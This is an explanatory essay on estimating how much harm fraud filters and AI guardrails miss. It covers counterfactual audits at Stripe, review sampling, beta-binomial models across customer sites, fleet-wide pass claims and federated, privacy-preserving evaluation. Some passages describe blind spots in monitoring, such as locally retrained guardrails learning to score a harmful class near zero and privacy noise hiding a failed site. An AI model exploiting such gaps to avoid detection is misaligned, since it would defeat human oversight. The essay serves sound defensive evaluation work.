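A company has to let through some of the payments it would otherwise block to learn about them. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explained how the payment company Stripe did this. The problem had appeared when a model was retrained after a year of blocking. The new model was much worse than the first, mainly because the fraud that the first model had blocked was missing from the new training data.

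In the simplest version, Stripe lets through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat's invented example has a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of these go ahead, and 4,000 turn out to be fraud. Because Stripe let through one in 20, each of those frauds represents 20, so the filter flagged an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, which makes the detection rate 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

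This calculation still depends on cardholders' complaints, but unreported fraud doesn't change the detection rate if cardholders overlook the same share of fraud at every score. If they overlook a tenth, both totals shrink by a tenth and the rate stays at 89%. Unreported cases do distort the detection rate of a guardrail, because only its misses go largely unreported.

Letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat recommends letting payments through most often just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very rarely at the highest scores. Each payment let through is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of going through. With enough data, the same records can test any number of new models and thresholds. But a payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of going through has a weight of 10,000. When Stripe tracked its detection rate over a rolling 90 days, the figure jumped whenever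 one of these payments entered or left the window.

A fraudster whose card is declined will often try again, so separate payments aren't independent. Manapat handles this by making one random decision for the whole checkout session.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Any such figure requires an estimate of how many blocked payments were legitimate. A company can make this estimate by letting through a random sample of the payments its filter would block and checking how many are legitimate.

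### Models for a single business

In 2026 Stripe began offering fraud models customized to one business, which combine that business's own data with signals from the whole Stripe network. Stripe's product head, Bakouch, reports in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that early adopters' models detect "at least 15% more fraud" with no increase in false positives. The post doesn't explain how Stripe measured this. A 15% increase would raise a detection rate from 50% to 57.5%, or from 80% to 92%. A rate above 87% can't rise by 15%, so if both models were compared on the same payments, the standard model was missing at least 13% of these businesses' fraud. The claim covers only early adopters, who may have had the most to gain.

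Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's guesses. Qu and colleagues had a language model write the training objective for eBay's fraud model, including a part for blocked payments. The version they selected uses the newest risk model's score to estimate how likely a blocked payment was to be fraud. On four later months of payments, the system's precision by value rose from 47% to 55% at the threshold that caught 80% of the fraud. This approach is useful for training, but an evaluator can't use it to measure how much fraud the newest model fails to recognize, since that model supplies the guesses. The test must use payments that the older system approved, because only those can produce a chargeback. Complaints about payments from the end of July also had only a month to arrive, compared with the 60 days that Manapat describes.

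### How much old labels can prove

If labels take two months to arrive, even a perfect audit measures only how the filter performed two months ago. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no method can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes. Until new labels arrive, the records could be identical whether every payment approved automatically today is genuine or every one is fraudulent. Monitoring the traffic doesn't solve this, because without labels it can detect only changes in the inputs (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026).

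Deng therefore requires the company to state in advance how quickly the error rate might rise. The method uses random audits to set an upper limit on the error rate, then adds that speed multiplied by the average age of the labels. The company can automate a decision only if the total stays within its risk limit.

Suppose a company will tolerate fraud in 1% of automatically approved payments. With fresh labels, about 300 random audits that find no fraud are enough to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the labels are eight weeks old and the rate might rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, it could have risen by 0.8 points since then, so the company needs about 1,500 clean audits to show that the old rate was below 0.2%. Deng's method would require more audits because its guarantee covers many thresholds and dates at once.

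### A guardrail with 100,000 requests

Guardrail evaluators have an advantage over fraud teams because a reviewer can usually tell from the text whether a blocked request was harmful, while the record of a stolen-card payment can look just like that of a genuine one. Nobody has to let a harmful request through to find out. Reviewers can also label requests the day they arrive, so the allowance for old labels can be small. Reading a logged request doesn't change what its sender does next, so reviewers can sample single requests instead of whole sessions.

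Suppose a site receives 100,000 requests in a month, 1,000 of them harmful. The guardrail blocks 800 of the harmful requests and 990 of the harmless ones, so its detection rate is 80%. Staff review every block and correctly identify the 800 harmful requests. Users report 20 of the 200 misses. If the site relies on user reports to count misses, it will calculate a detection rate of 800 out of 820, or 97.6%.

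Now the site also reviews a random 2% of the 98,210 requests that the guardrail passed, where the customer allows this. Reviewers will find about four misses in those 1,964 requests. Each represents 50 misses among all the passed requests, which gives an estimate of 200 misses and a detection rate of 80%. The estimate is right on average but very imprecise. Finding four misses is compatible with a total of about 55 to 510, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 61% to 94%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take roughly 16,000 reviews.

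A better plan is to review more requests that scored just below the threshold, as Stripe does just above it. Suppose that 180 of the 200 misses are among the 2,000 highest-scoring requests that passed. The site could divide the same 1,964 reviews like this:

| Passed requests | Number | Misses among them | Reviewed | Misses found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 180 | 500 | 45 | 4 |
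| All others | 96,210 | 20 | 1,464 | 0.3 | 66 |

The reviewers will usually find about 45 misses in the first group and none in the second. Because 1,464 clean reviews can't rule out about 240 misses among the second group's 96,210 requests, the interval runs from 63% to 86%. The extra reviews near the threshold have lowered the top of this range a good deal but hardly moved the bottom. If the evaluator could be sure that the second group contained no misses, the interval would shrink to between 78% and 85%.

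### Harm that scores near zero

The low-scoring group matters most when a site variant has learned from its feedback to treat a whole class of harmful requests as safe. Suppose 200 requests in the second group that seemed harmless belong to such a class. The true detection rate is then 800 out of 1,200, or 67%. Under the plan in the table, the site would have a 97% chance of finding at least one low-scoring miss. If it reviewed only one in 1,000 low-scoring requests, it would have an 80% chance of finding none and would probably report a detection rate of about 82%.

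Stripe can sample rarely far above its threshold, because its model scores those payments as almost certainly fraud. Frauds scored near zero go through, and Stripe learns about them when cardholders complain. Nobody complains about the items far below a guardrail's threshold, so the site should keep a minimum sampling rate for every score, however low.

The site can also choose which requests to review using something other than the variant's own score. The vendor still has the base guardrail, so the site could run it on the requests the variant passed and review more of those the base version would have blocked. Such disagreements are most likely due to local learning. The sampling weights stay valid as long as the site records each request's chance of review, but this method won't help find harm that both versions score low.

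Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless passed requests as harmful, the 2% audit will find about 14 apparent misses instead of four, and the estimated detection rate will fall from 80% to 54%. The site should get a second opinion on every apparent miss, which takes little work for 14 requests. Reviewers can also label a harmful request as harmless when it is harmful only in light of an earlier conversation.

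Blocked and passed requests have to be labelled to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A site would make this mistake if experts labelled its blocked requests and a cheap model labelled the passed ones.

The labelled requests remain useful after the guardrail changes. The site can run its next variant on them before release and apply the same weights. This requires no new reviews, but the result applies only to last month's traffic. Measuring new traffic at every site takes far more reviews. Auditing 2% of passed requests at 200 sites like this one would take nearly 400,000 reviews a month, and each site's detection rate would still be uncertain by more than 30 percentage points.

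## Inferring detection rates from a sample of sites

A vendor that can't review 400,000 requests a month can test some of its sites and infer the detection rates of the rest. The estimate has two sources of error. Each tested site's measured rate differs from its true rate because the test uses a limited number of harmful items, and the tested sites differ from the untested ones. Using more items per site reduces only the first error. Below, a case is a harmful item that already has a correct label, and getting that label takes work like that of the fraud teams.

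### A model with two levels

Statisticians describe this situation with a two-level model. Site i has a true detection rate d_i, which comes from a population of possible rates. The site's guardrail then flags x_i of m cases, and x_i varies by chance, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin:

d_i ~ Beta(a, b), and x_i ~ Binomial(m, d_i).

The beta distribution is a flexible curve over rates between 0 and 1, with mean μ = a/(a + b). The two levels together form the beta-binomial model.

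The intraclass correlation measures how much sites differ:

ρ = σ² / (μ(1 − μ)) = 1/(a + b + 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates. It is the correlation between the verdicts on two cases from the same site. If every site has the same detection rate, ρ is 0. If each site catches either everything or nothing, ρ is 1.

Suppose the average detection rate is 90% and ρ is 0.1. Then σ is 9.5 points, a is 8.1 and b is 0.9. The curve is lopsided because rates can't go above 100%. Half of the sites have detection rates above about 93%, 14% have rates below 80%, and one in 20 has a rate below about 70%.

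The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and a vendor should estimate its own from a pilot. Measured rates vary more than true ones, so the vendor has to remove the sampling error. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, derive a correction for vaccination surveys, in which the clusters are typically villages:

σ̂² = (m·s² − p̂(1 − p̂)) / (m − 1),

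where s is the standard deviation of the measured rates and p̂ is their average. With 20 cases per site, an average of 90% and a measured spread of 11.4 points, the true spread is 9.5 points. If all the sites were identical, their measured rates would still have a spread of 6.7 points.

An estimate of ρ from one fleet may not fit another. In the vaccination data, both ρ and σ fell as coverage rose, so Hund and colleagues advise using past data only from areas with similar coverage. Some software for fitting logistic models reports a correlation for a hidden continuous scale instead of for the yes-or-no verdicts. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using the hidden-scale figure to calculate sample sizes. In this example, that figure would be about 0.25.

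### Many sites or many cases

Cases from the same site partly repeat one another's information about the fleet. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the factor by which this inflates the variance of the estimated average. Dividing the total number of cases by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. With μ at 90% and ρ at 0.1, the results are:

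| Sites | Cases per site | Total cases | Effective sample size | 95% margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 | ±3.2 points |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 480 | ±2.7 points |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 498 | ±2.6 points |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 3,450 | ±1.0 points |

Ten thousand cases from 500 sites give an effective sample size about seven times as large as the same number of cases from 50 sites. With 50 sites, the effective sample size cannot exceed 500, the number of sites divided by ρ, however many cases are collected.

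Adding a site may cost far more than labelling another case at an existing one. If it costs C times as much, the cheapest design for a given margin of error uses about √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ) cases per site, which is 30 when C is 100 and ρ is 0.1.

These calculations assume that each site is tested on a fresh sample of cases. If every site gets the same test set, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores, and adding sites won't average out that error.

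### The average and the next site

With 50 sites and 200 cases each, a measured average detection rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 93%. The interval describes only the average across sites, though a customer could easily misread it to mean that its own guardrail catches at least 87%. At one site in 20, the guardrail may still catch less than about 70%.

A prediction interval answers the customer's question, because it gives a range for the true rate at one more site. The usual formula, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* examines, is

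μ̂ ± t·√(σ̂² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is about 2 for 50 sites. Testing more sites shrinks SE toward zero but leaves σ̂² in place, so the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the real differences between sites.

In the example, the formula gives a range of 71% to 109%. The upper end is impossibly high because the formula assumes that true rates follow a symmetrical bell curve. The middle 95% of the beta curve runs from 65% to nearly 100%, which is more realistic, though it ignores the uncertainty in μ and ρ.

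Even the beta curve can give the wrong share of very weak sites. Hund and colleagues found that replacing it with another distribution barely changed the error rates of their surveys, but those surveys classify an area by its average, not by its weakest sites. In the invented fleet where ten of 100 sites caught 40%, the average was 89.5% and ρ was 0.29. A beta curve with that average and ρ puts about 3% of sites at or below 41%, compared with the true 10%. An evaluator who suspects a cluster of failing sites should plot the measured rates and consider a model with two groups.

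A prediction also applies only to a site that resembles the tested ones. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* expresses this as exchangeability, which means roughly that nothing known in advance suggests the new unit will do better or worse than the others. A school fails this condition if all the tested sites are banks, and so does a new site if all the tested ones have been retraining their monitors for two years.

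### Borrowing strength from other sites

The two-level model can also improve the estimate for a tested site that has few cases. Suppose a guardrail catches 6 of 10 cases. Its measured rate is 60%, but most sites in the fleet do much better and ten cases are weak evidence. The model's estimate is

(x_i + a) / (m + a + b) = (6 + 8.1) / (10 + 9) = 74%.

The rest of the fleet counts as nine extra cases, of which the guardrail caught 8.1. If the site had caught 120 of 200 cases, the same formula would give 61%, because nine extra cases have little effect on a sample of 200. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or say that the site "borrows strength" from the others. *FedPop* (Kotelevskii, Vono and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to train personalized models for clients with little data.

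Without shrinkage, the sites at the top and bottom of a ranking are mostly small ones. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) reanalyzed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named the best and worst. The rates varied more among small trusts, as expected from chance alone. For guardrail sites with ten cases each, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 9.0 points to 6.5.

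The estimates improve on average across all the sites, but the estimate for a site that really is failing gets worse. If a guardrail's true rate is 40% and it catches 4 of 10 cases, the model's estimate is 64%.

Medicare, the US public health insurer, had this problem on its website for comparing hospitals. Its model moved each hospital's estimated death rate after a heart attack toward the national average of about 15%, and moved it most for hospitals with few patients. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals and found that the model made small hospitals look average. No single small hospital had enough patients to reveal this error, but small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates. They fixed the problem by moving each hospital's estimate toward the rates of similar-sized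 hospitals, and the new model predicted later deaths better.

In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a report for the agency that runs Medicare, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) defended shrinkage, arguing that the raw rates of very small hospitals contain little information. But they also made it a top priority to evaluate shrinkage targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics. They were cautious about using the number of patients treated as one of those characteristics, since it can be a result of quality as well as a cause. Feedback volume at a guardrail site has the same weakness, because a guardrail that wrongly blocks many requests generates many complaints. Ash and colleagues suggested using volume from before the period under assessment, and guardrail evaluators could do the same.

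The right amount of shrinkage depends on which mistake is worse. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals that each had 200 heart-surgery patients, some with twice the average rate of death or major complications. Models with shrinkage missed 90.6% of these bad hospitals, and models without it missed 65.3%. But of the hospitals labelled bad, 38.9% were actually average without shrinkage, compared with 5.3% with it. Glance and colleagues favor shrinkage if labelling an average hospital as bad is the worse mistake. A vendor checking guardrails should probably make the opposite choice, since wrongly flagging a working guardrail only leads to another test, while missing a faulty one lets harmful requests through.

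A vendor can at least publish each site's raw result alongside its shrunken estimate. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) recommends never publishing the shrunken estimate alone. The model can also give the probability that a site's true detection rate is below a floor, which *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (1997) proposed for hospitals. The site that caught 6 of 10 cases has an estimate of 74%, but there is nearly a one-in-three chance that its true rate is below 70%, which is a good reason to test it again.

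### What 59 passing sites can show

A vendor may prefer to claim that nearly all its sites meet a standard. This claim requires no assumption about how detection rates are distributed across sites. If fewer than 95% of the sites in a large fleet would pass a test, the chance that n randomly chosen sites all pass is below 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 sites and 4.8% for 59. If 59 randomly chosen sites all pass, the vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the fleet would pass.

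The same calculation gives a sample of 29 sites for a claim about 90% of the fleet and 299 for a claim about 99%. A small fleet needs fewer because the sample covers a larger share of it. In a fleet of 200 sites, a sample of 47 is enough for the 95% claim.

The plan often rejects good fleets. If 99% of sites would pass, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of including a failure. The vendor can instead decide in advance to sample 93 sites and allow one failure. It can't start with 59, find a failure and then add 34 more, because that gives a bad fleet two chances to pass. The risk of wrongly approving a fleet in which 95% of sites pass would rise from 5% to about 7.5%.

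The claim depends on random choice, on a test that can identify a failing site, and on nothing having changed since the test. The requirement for an accurate test affects how many cases each site needs. Hund and colleagues' surveys set an upper level that should pass and a lower level that should fail, and they accept that areas in between could go either way. Suppose the levels are 90% and 70%, and a site passes if it catches at least 80% of its cases:

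| Cases per site | A site at 70% wrongly passes | A site at 90% wrongly fails | All 59 sites pass if every site is at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 4% | 7% |
| 200 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | over 99% |

Testing 500 sites with 20 cases each gives an excellent estimate of the average detection rate, but 20 cases are too few to judge a single site. For the pass-or-fail claim, it is better to test 59 sites with 200 cases each, or 11,800 cases in total. Even if all 59 sites pass, the result supports only the claim that at least 95% of sites catch more than 70% of harmful requests, because a site that catches between 70% and 90% might pass. Many sites won't have 200 harmful requests of their own, and if the evaluator uses a common test set instead, the claim covers only that set.

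The 59-site rule puts no limit on how low the worst site's detection rate can be. In the fleet of 200, ten sites could still be failing after 47 passes, and those ten might catch nothing. To be 95% confident that no site fails, the evaluator would have to test 190 of the 200. Veterinary researchers distinguish between showing that few herds are infected and showing that none are. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* calculates the confidence that fewer than 0.2% of Danish dairy herds are infected separately from the confidence that the country is free of the disease. It uses a limit ten times lower for the claim of freedom.

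### Detection and false alarms together

A monitor that flags everything passes any detection test, so passing should also require a low false-positive rate. The detection and false-positive rates both depend on the monitor's threshold, so averaging them separately across sites is misleading.

Averaging detection rates and false-positive rates separately across sites can make a guardrail look worse than it is. Suppose two sites run the same weights at different thresholds. One catches 95% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the other catches 80% and flags 2%. The averages are 87.5% and 6%. But if the scores for harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 6% of harmless items would catch about 91% of harmful ones.

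Researchers who combine studies of medical tests face the same difficulty, and their standard solution is the bivariate model from *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures* (Reitsma, Glas and colleagues, 2005). Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate. The model converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and treats each study's pair of true values as one draw from a two-dimensional bell curve, which has two averages, two between-study variances and a correlation. In the two-site example, averaging the log-odds gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, which is close to what the guardrail would achieve at a single threshold.

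The correlation between sensitivity and specificity helps explain why sites differ. If sites have equally good guardrails but different thresholds, those with higher sensitivity have lower specificity, and the correlation is negative. If some guardrails are better than others, or face easier traffic, it can be positive. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, a review of AI systems that detect dental lesions on scans, combined seven studies and found a sensitivity of 88.2%, a specificity of 85.1% and a correlation of +0.62. Differences in threshold therefore don't seem to explain most of the variation, although seven studies are too few to estimate a correlation well.

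When thresholds differ, the combined detection and false-positive rates correspond to an unspecified average threshold, which *The Effects of Early Bispectral Index to Predict Poor Neurological Function* calls clinically unhelpful. *Evidence Synthesis of Diagnostic Test Accuracy for Decision Making* (Derezea, Ades and colleagues, 2024), guidance written for the English health-technology agency NICE, describes a model that uses results at several stated thresholds to estimate both rates at any of them. This model would suit sites that share weights. Scores aren't comparable across sites that retrain, so the evaluator should compare their detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

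### Choosing which sites to test

How an evaluator draws the sample determines which fleet-wide figure the sample estimates. If every site has the same chance of selection, the plain average of the results estimates the average over sites. If a site's chance is proportional to its harmful traffic and each selected site supplies the same number of cases, the plain average estimates the traffic-weighted rate. Under the second plan, 59 passes support a claim about sites that carry 95% of the harmful traffic, which could be a small minority of customers. When one site is as large as the one in the invented fleet that received half of the harmful items, an evaluator who wants the traffic-weighted rate should always test that site and sample only from the others.

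Relying on volunteers can bias either plan. If customers with weak guardrails always decline, 59 volunteers could all pass in a fleet where half of the sites would fail. Replacing a customer that declines with a more willing one causes the same bias. A cautious evaluator counts each refusal as a failure. Alternatively, the vendor can ask for consent before drawing the sample and limit its claim to the sites that agreed. If 150 of 200 sites agree and the sample supports the claim that 95% of them would pass, the vendor has shown that about 71% of the whole fleet would pass.

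Suppose a vendor trains one adapter for 40 banks. A simple random sample of sites still gives a valid picture of the fleet on the day of the test, because the calculation relies on random selection, not on the sites being unrelated. But one bad update could damage the monitor at all 40 banks next month, so their passes are much weaker evidence of future performance than passes at 40 unrelated sites would be. The number of separately updated groups is a better guide than the number of sites to how much evidence the vendor has about later performance. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring more than one member of a cluster adds nothing if all its members are identical. The vendor can test the shared adapter once on the common test set and use visits to individual banks to study their traffic.

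Stratifying means dividing the fleet into groups and sampling from each. It is sensible to group sites by age and feedback volume, because both affect how far a site may have moved from the base guardrail. If these groups account for half of the between-site variance, stratifying a sample of 50 sites in proportion to group size cuts the margin of error for the average from 2.7 points to 1.9.

A fleet-wide sample also gives little information about any one group of sites. Suppose 50 of the 200 sites are old and have heavy feedback. A random sample of 59 will include about 15 of them. If all 15 pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that at least 43 of the 50 (86%) would pass. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% would pass requires testing 31 of them, with no failures. Since local learning has had the most time to cause damage at these sites, the evaluator should sample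 them at a higher rate than the others, then weight each group by its size when calculating a fleet-wide average.

### How soon results expire

A guardrail can change the day after it passes, so confidence in the fleet should fall with time. Researchers who monitor animal and human diseases have a simple rule for this, which *Utility of surveillance data for planning for dengue elimination in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* applies to each new period:

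new confidence = old confidence × (1 − chance that the disease has returned).

For a guardrail fleet, the equivalent of the disease returning is the share of passing sites dropping below 95%. The method starts with an assumed probability, often 50%, that the fleet meets this standard, and 59 passes raise it to about 95%. If the chance of a drop is 3% a month, the probability falls to 79% after six months and 66% after a year.

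New tests raise confidence again, but only up to a ceiling. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, derives this ceiling from the chance that the disease is introduced in each period and the chance that surveillance would detect it. By the same reasoning, small, frequent tests work better for guardrails than large, infrequent ones. If a vendor tests 59 sites every six months and they always pass, its confidence eventually swings between 99% just after a test and 82% just before the next. If it instead tests ten randomly chosen sites every month, almost the same number of tests a year, its confidence stays between 93% and 95%.

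All of this depends on the assumed chance of a drop, which is hard to know. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* used 22 years of evidence from an Australian island to estimate the probability that fewer than 2% of the koalas there were infected. The probability was 99.5% if the yearly risk of introduction was 1%, and 87.7% if it was 20%. The assumed risk can also be too low. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a livestock disease in Georgia and Armenia, first used yearly risks of 1% and 5%. The disease then reappeared in Georgia eight years after the previous outbreak, which suggests a risk closer to 12%.

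A guardrail vendor has better information than a veterinarian because it can log every retraining. It could estimate the risk from how often sites that passed one audit failed the next, and raise that estimate for months with many updates. If the vendor changes the update rule or ships a new base guardrail to every site, it should treat the earlier results as out of date and draw a new sample.

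## Scoring every site without collecting its data

A vendor can test every site, rather than a sample, by having each one run the test on its own computers and send back only the results. Researchers call this federated evaluation. A customer that would never hand over its logs may still agree to it, because the labelled traffic stays on the customer's computers.

### Google's test on phones

Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, used the method on a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Google had one shared model with 1.4 million weights and wanted to know whether people would be better off with copies fine-tuned on their own typing. Its server sent the shared model to phones that were idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Each phone then did the following:

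1. It split its stored text by time, keeping the older 80% for training and the newest 20% for testing.
2. It scored the shared model on the test text.
3. It fine-tuned a personal copy on the training text.
4. It scored the personal copy on the same test text.
5. It sent the pair of scores to the server.

The server subtracted one score from the other and built a histogram of the differences. Neither the text nor the personal weights left the phone. Because each phone tested both models on the same text, the predictability of the user's typing didn't affect the difference. The equivalent for guardrails is to run the base guardrail and the site variant on the same local test set.

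With the best settings, the average share of words predicted correctly rose from 16.6% to 19%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. Wang and colleagues don't give the share of users whose predictions got worse, but they report that "a large portion" did when the phones trained on small batches of text with a high learning rate (the step size η in training). The best setting could also depend on whether it was judged by the average or the histogram. In one comparison, a low learning rate gave the higher average gain, 1.8 points against 1.5, but a high one gave more users a gain above two points, 39% against 29%. The high rate also produced more large drops in accuracy.

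Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motley*, do give the share that got worse. They fine-tuned shared models for individual clients on four public datasets:

| Task | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Clients that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 84.4% | 90.3% | 5.2% |
| Photos of landmarks | 56.4% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| Next word, Stack Overflow posts | 26.9% | 28.2% | 14% |
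| Next word, TED talks | 16.0% | 16.2% | 40% |

In the last row, the average rose slightly while two in five clients lost accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to small local datasets and to using the same training settings for every client. Some of the losses may be noise, because many clients also had few test examples. If fine-tuning had no effect, noise alone could make nearly half of the clients look worse.

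Wang and colleagues propose a gate that deploys a personal model only if it does better than the shared one on the phone's own test text, though they didn't try it on live predictions. A gate for a guardrail should compare detection and false-positive rates instead of overall accuracy, which can rise when a variant flags less.

One site's comparison may also be inconclusive. Suppose the base guardrail catches 27 of a site's 30 harmful test items and the variant catches 24. The variant misses four items that the base catches and catches one that the base misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur three times in eight. But if 1,000 sites each reported a similar split, the variants would have missed about 4,000 items that the base caught and caught about 1,000 that it missed, leaving no doubt that the vendor's update rule was lowering detection.

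Apple uses a similar system to tune the settings that personalize news and speech recognition. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*. They found results from single devices too uncertain to interpret and relied on totals across many devices. Hospitals have also used this approach. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report a competition that tested models for outlining brain tumors on scans at 32 institutions. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, which describes the software, gives the number of models as 41. The models did well on average, but their performance dropped at some institutions. Every institution ran the same weights, so the drops must have come from the institutions' own data.

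### Sending counts instead of rates

Sites should report counts, because averaging their detection rates can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose two sites each receive 1,000 requests. The first flags 90 of its 100 harmful requests, or 90%, and the second flags 4 of its 10, or 40%. Common federated software would weight these rates by the number of requests, which gives an average of 65%. The two sites together flagged 94 of 110 harmful requests, so the correct rate is 85%.

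Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, measured errors of this kind with four simulated participants. For one version of precision, the average weighted by sample size differed from the true pooled value by up to 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error disappeared when participants sent raw counts and the server calculated the metric from the totals.

Most of the fleet-wide figures can be computed from sums across sites. The weighted average is the total number of harmful cases flagged divided by the total number of harmful cases. The plain average is the sum of the sites' detection rates divided by the number of sites. Adding the sum of the squared rates gives the spread used to predict a new site's rate. To compute the share of sites above a floor, each site sends a 1 if its rate is above the floor and a 0 otherwise. The worst site's rate isn't a sum, but a histogram of site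 rates shows roughly where it lies.

Counts at the live threshold don't show what would happen at another threshold. For that, Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, use score histograms. Each site divides the range of scores into bins and counts the harmful and harmless items in each, and the server adds up the counts. The detection rate at any bin boundary is the number of harmful items above it divided by all the harmful items. The AUROC is approximately

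(1 / PN) Σ_i p_i (Σ_{j<i} n_j + ½ n_i),

where p_i and n_i are the harmful and harmless items in bin i, and P and N are their totals. The formula counts every pair in which the harmful item is in a higher bin, plus half of the pairs that share a bin, since the server can't tell which item in those pairs scored higher.

For example, three bins, from low scores to high, might hold 1, 3 and 16 harmful items and 80, 15 and 5 harmless ones. The estimate is then 0.93, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.98. More bins narrow this range. Cormode and Markov prove that 50 bins with equal numbers of items keep the error within 0.01, and that 100 bins reduce it to about 0.0001 if the scores are spread smoothly.

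Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, extend this to the whole curve. With about 100 points, the area between the estimated and true ROC curves was often close to 0.001. Adding up the histograms took each client about 1.5 seconds and less than a megabyte of communication, so neither time nor bandwidth is an obstacle.

The resulting curve, however, is the one the server would get by merging every site's raw scores. A vendor wants that curve if all sites run the same weights, but if each site has its own, the curve has the same flaw as the spam track's pseudo-corpus. Each site can fix this before filling in its histogram by replacing each harmful item's score with the share of its own harmless items that score at least as high. The site would catch an item with a value of 2% if it accepted a false-positive rate of 2%. The summed histogram then gives the fleet's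 weighted detection rate at any false-positive rate that all sites share.

### What secure aggregation and differential privacy hide

Even a count can reveal something a customer wants to keep private, such as how many of its users ask for help with self-harm. Two techniques address this, and they hide different things.

Secure aggregation reveals the total across sites while hiding each site's count. In a simple version, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Every report looks random, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds the reports together. The total is exact, so someone who knows every other site's count can subtract those counts from the total to recover the remaining one. A vendor could also recover a new customer's count by comparing the totals from before and after the customer joined, if nothing else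 had changed.

Differential privacy adds random noise to the output so that adding or removing any one item in the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a count, Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Suppose a site has 30 harmful cases and adds this noise to the number it flagged. Its detection rate will be off by about 1.4/30, or 4.7 points. The average over 1,000 such sites will be off by only 4.7/√1,000, or 0.15 points, because the errors mostly cancel. Combining the two techniques reduces that error to about 0.005 points. Secure aggregation hides the individual reports, so each site needs to add only a small share of the noise, and the shares add up to what one site would otherwise add alone.

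Privacy protections can let a vendor measure the fleet's average detection rate while hiding a site that has failed. If one of the 1,000 sites stopped catching anything, an average of 90% would fall to 89.91%. That drop is smaller than the 0.15 percentage points of noise in the average when each site adds its own noise. Secure aggregation would also prevent the vendor from seeing which site had failed.

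How much noise a site needs depends on what it wants to protect. All the figures below are standard deviations in percentage points for 1,000 sites with 30 cases each, with a total ε of 1:

| What the noise protects | One site's rate | Average, each site adds full noise | Average, one shared dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, in one report | 4.7 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| One item, in 12 monthly reports on the same test set | 57 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
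| All 30 items at a site | 141 | 4.5 | 0.14 |

Even with the noise in the top row, a site whose monitor catches 12 cases out of 30 would stand out from one that catches 27. A fall from 90% to 80% is a difference of only three catches and could easily go unnoticed, especially since testing on 30 cases already has a sampling error of 5.5 points. The noise is higher in the middle row because repeated reports on the same items use up the privacy allowance, so a site that scores each new variant on a fixed local test set has to add more noise to every report.

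A customer needs the option in the bottom row if the detection rate itself is secret. *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) objects that differential privacy, as researchers usually apply it, protects single records but lets the server infer a participant's AUROC. It proposes calculating the AUROC on encrypted data instead.

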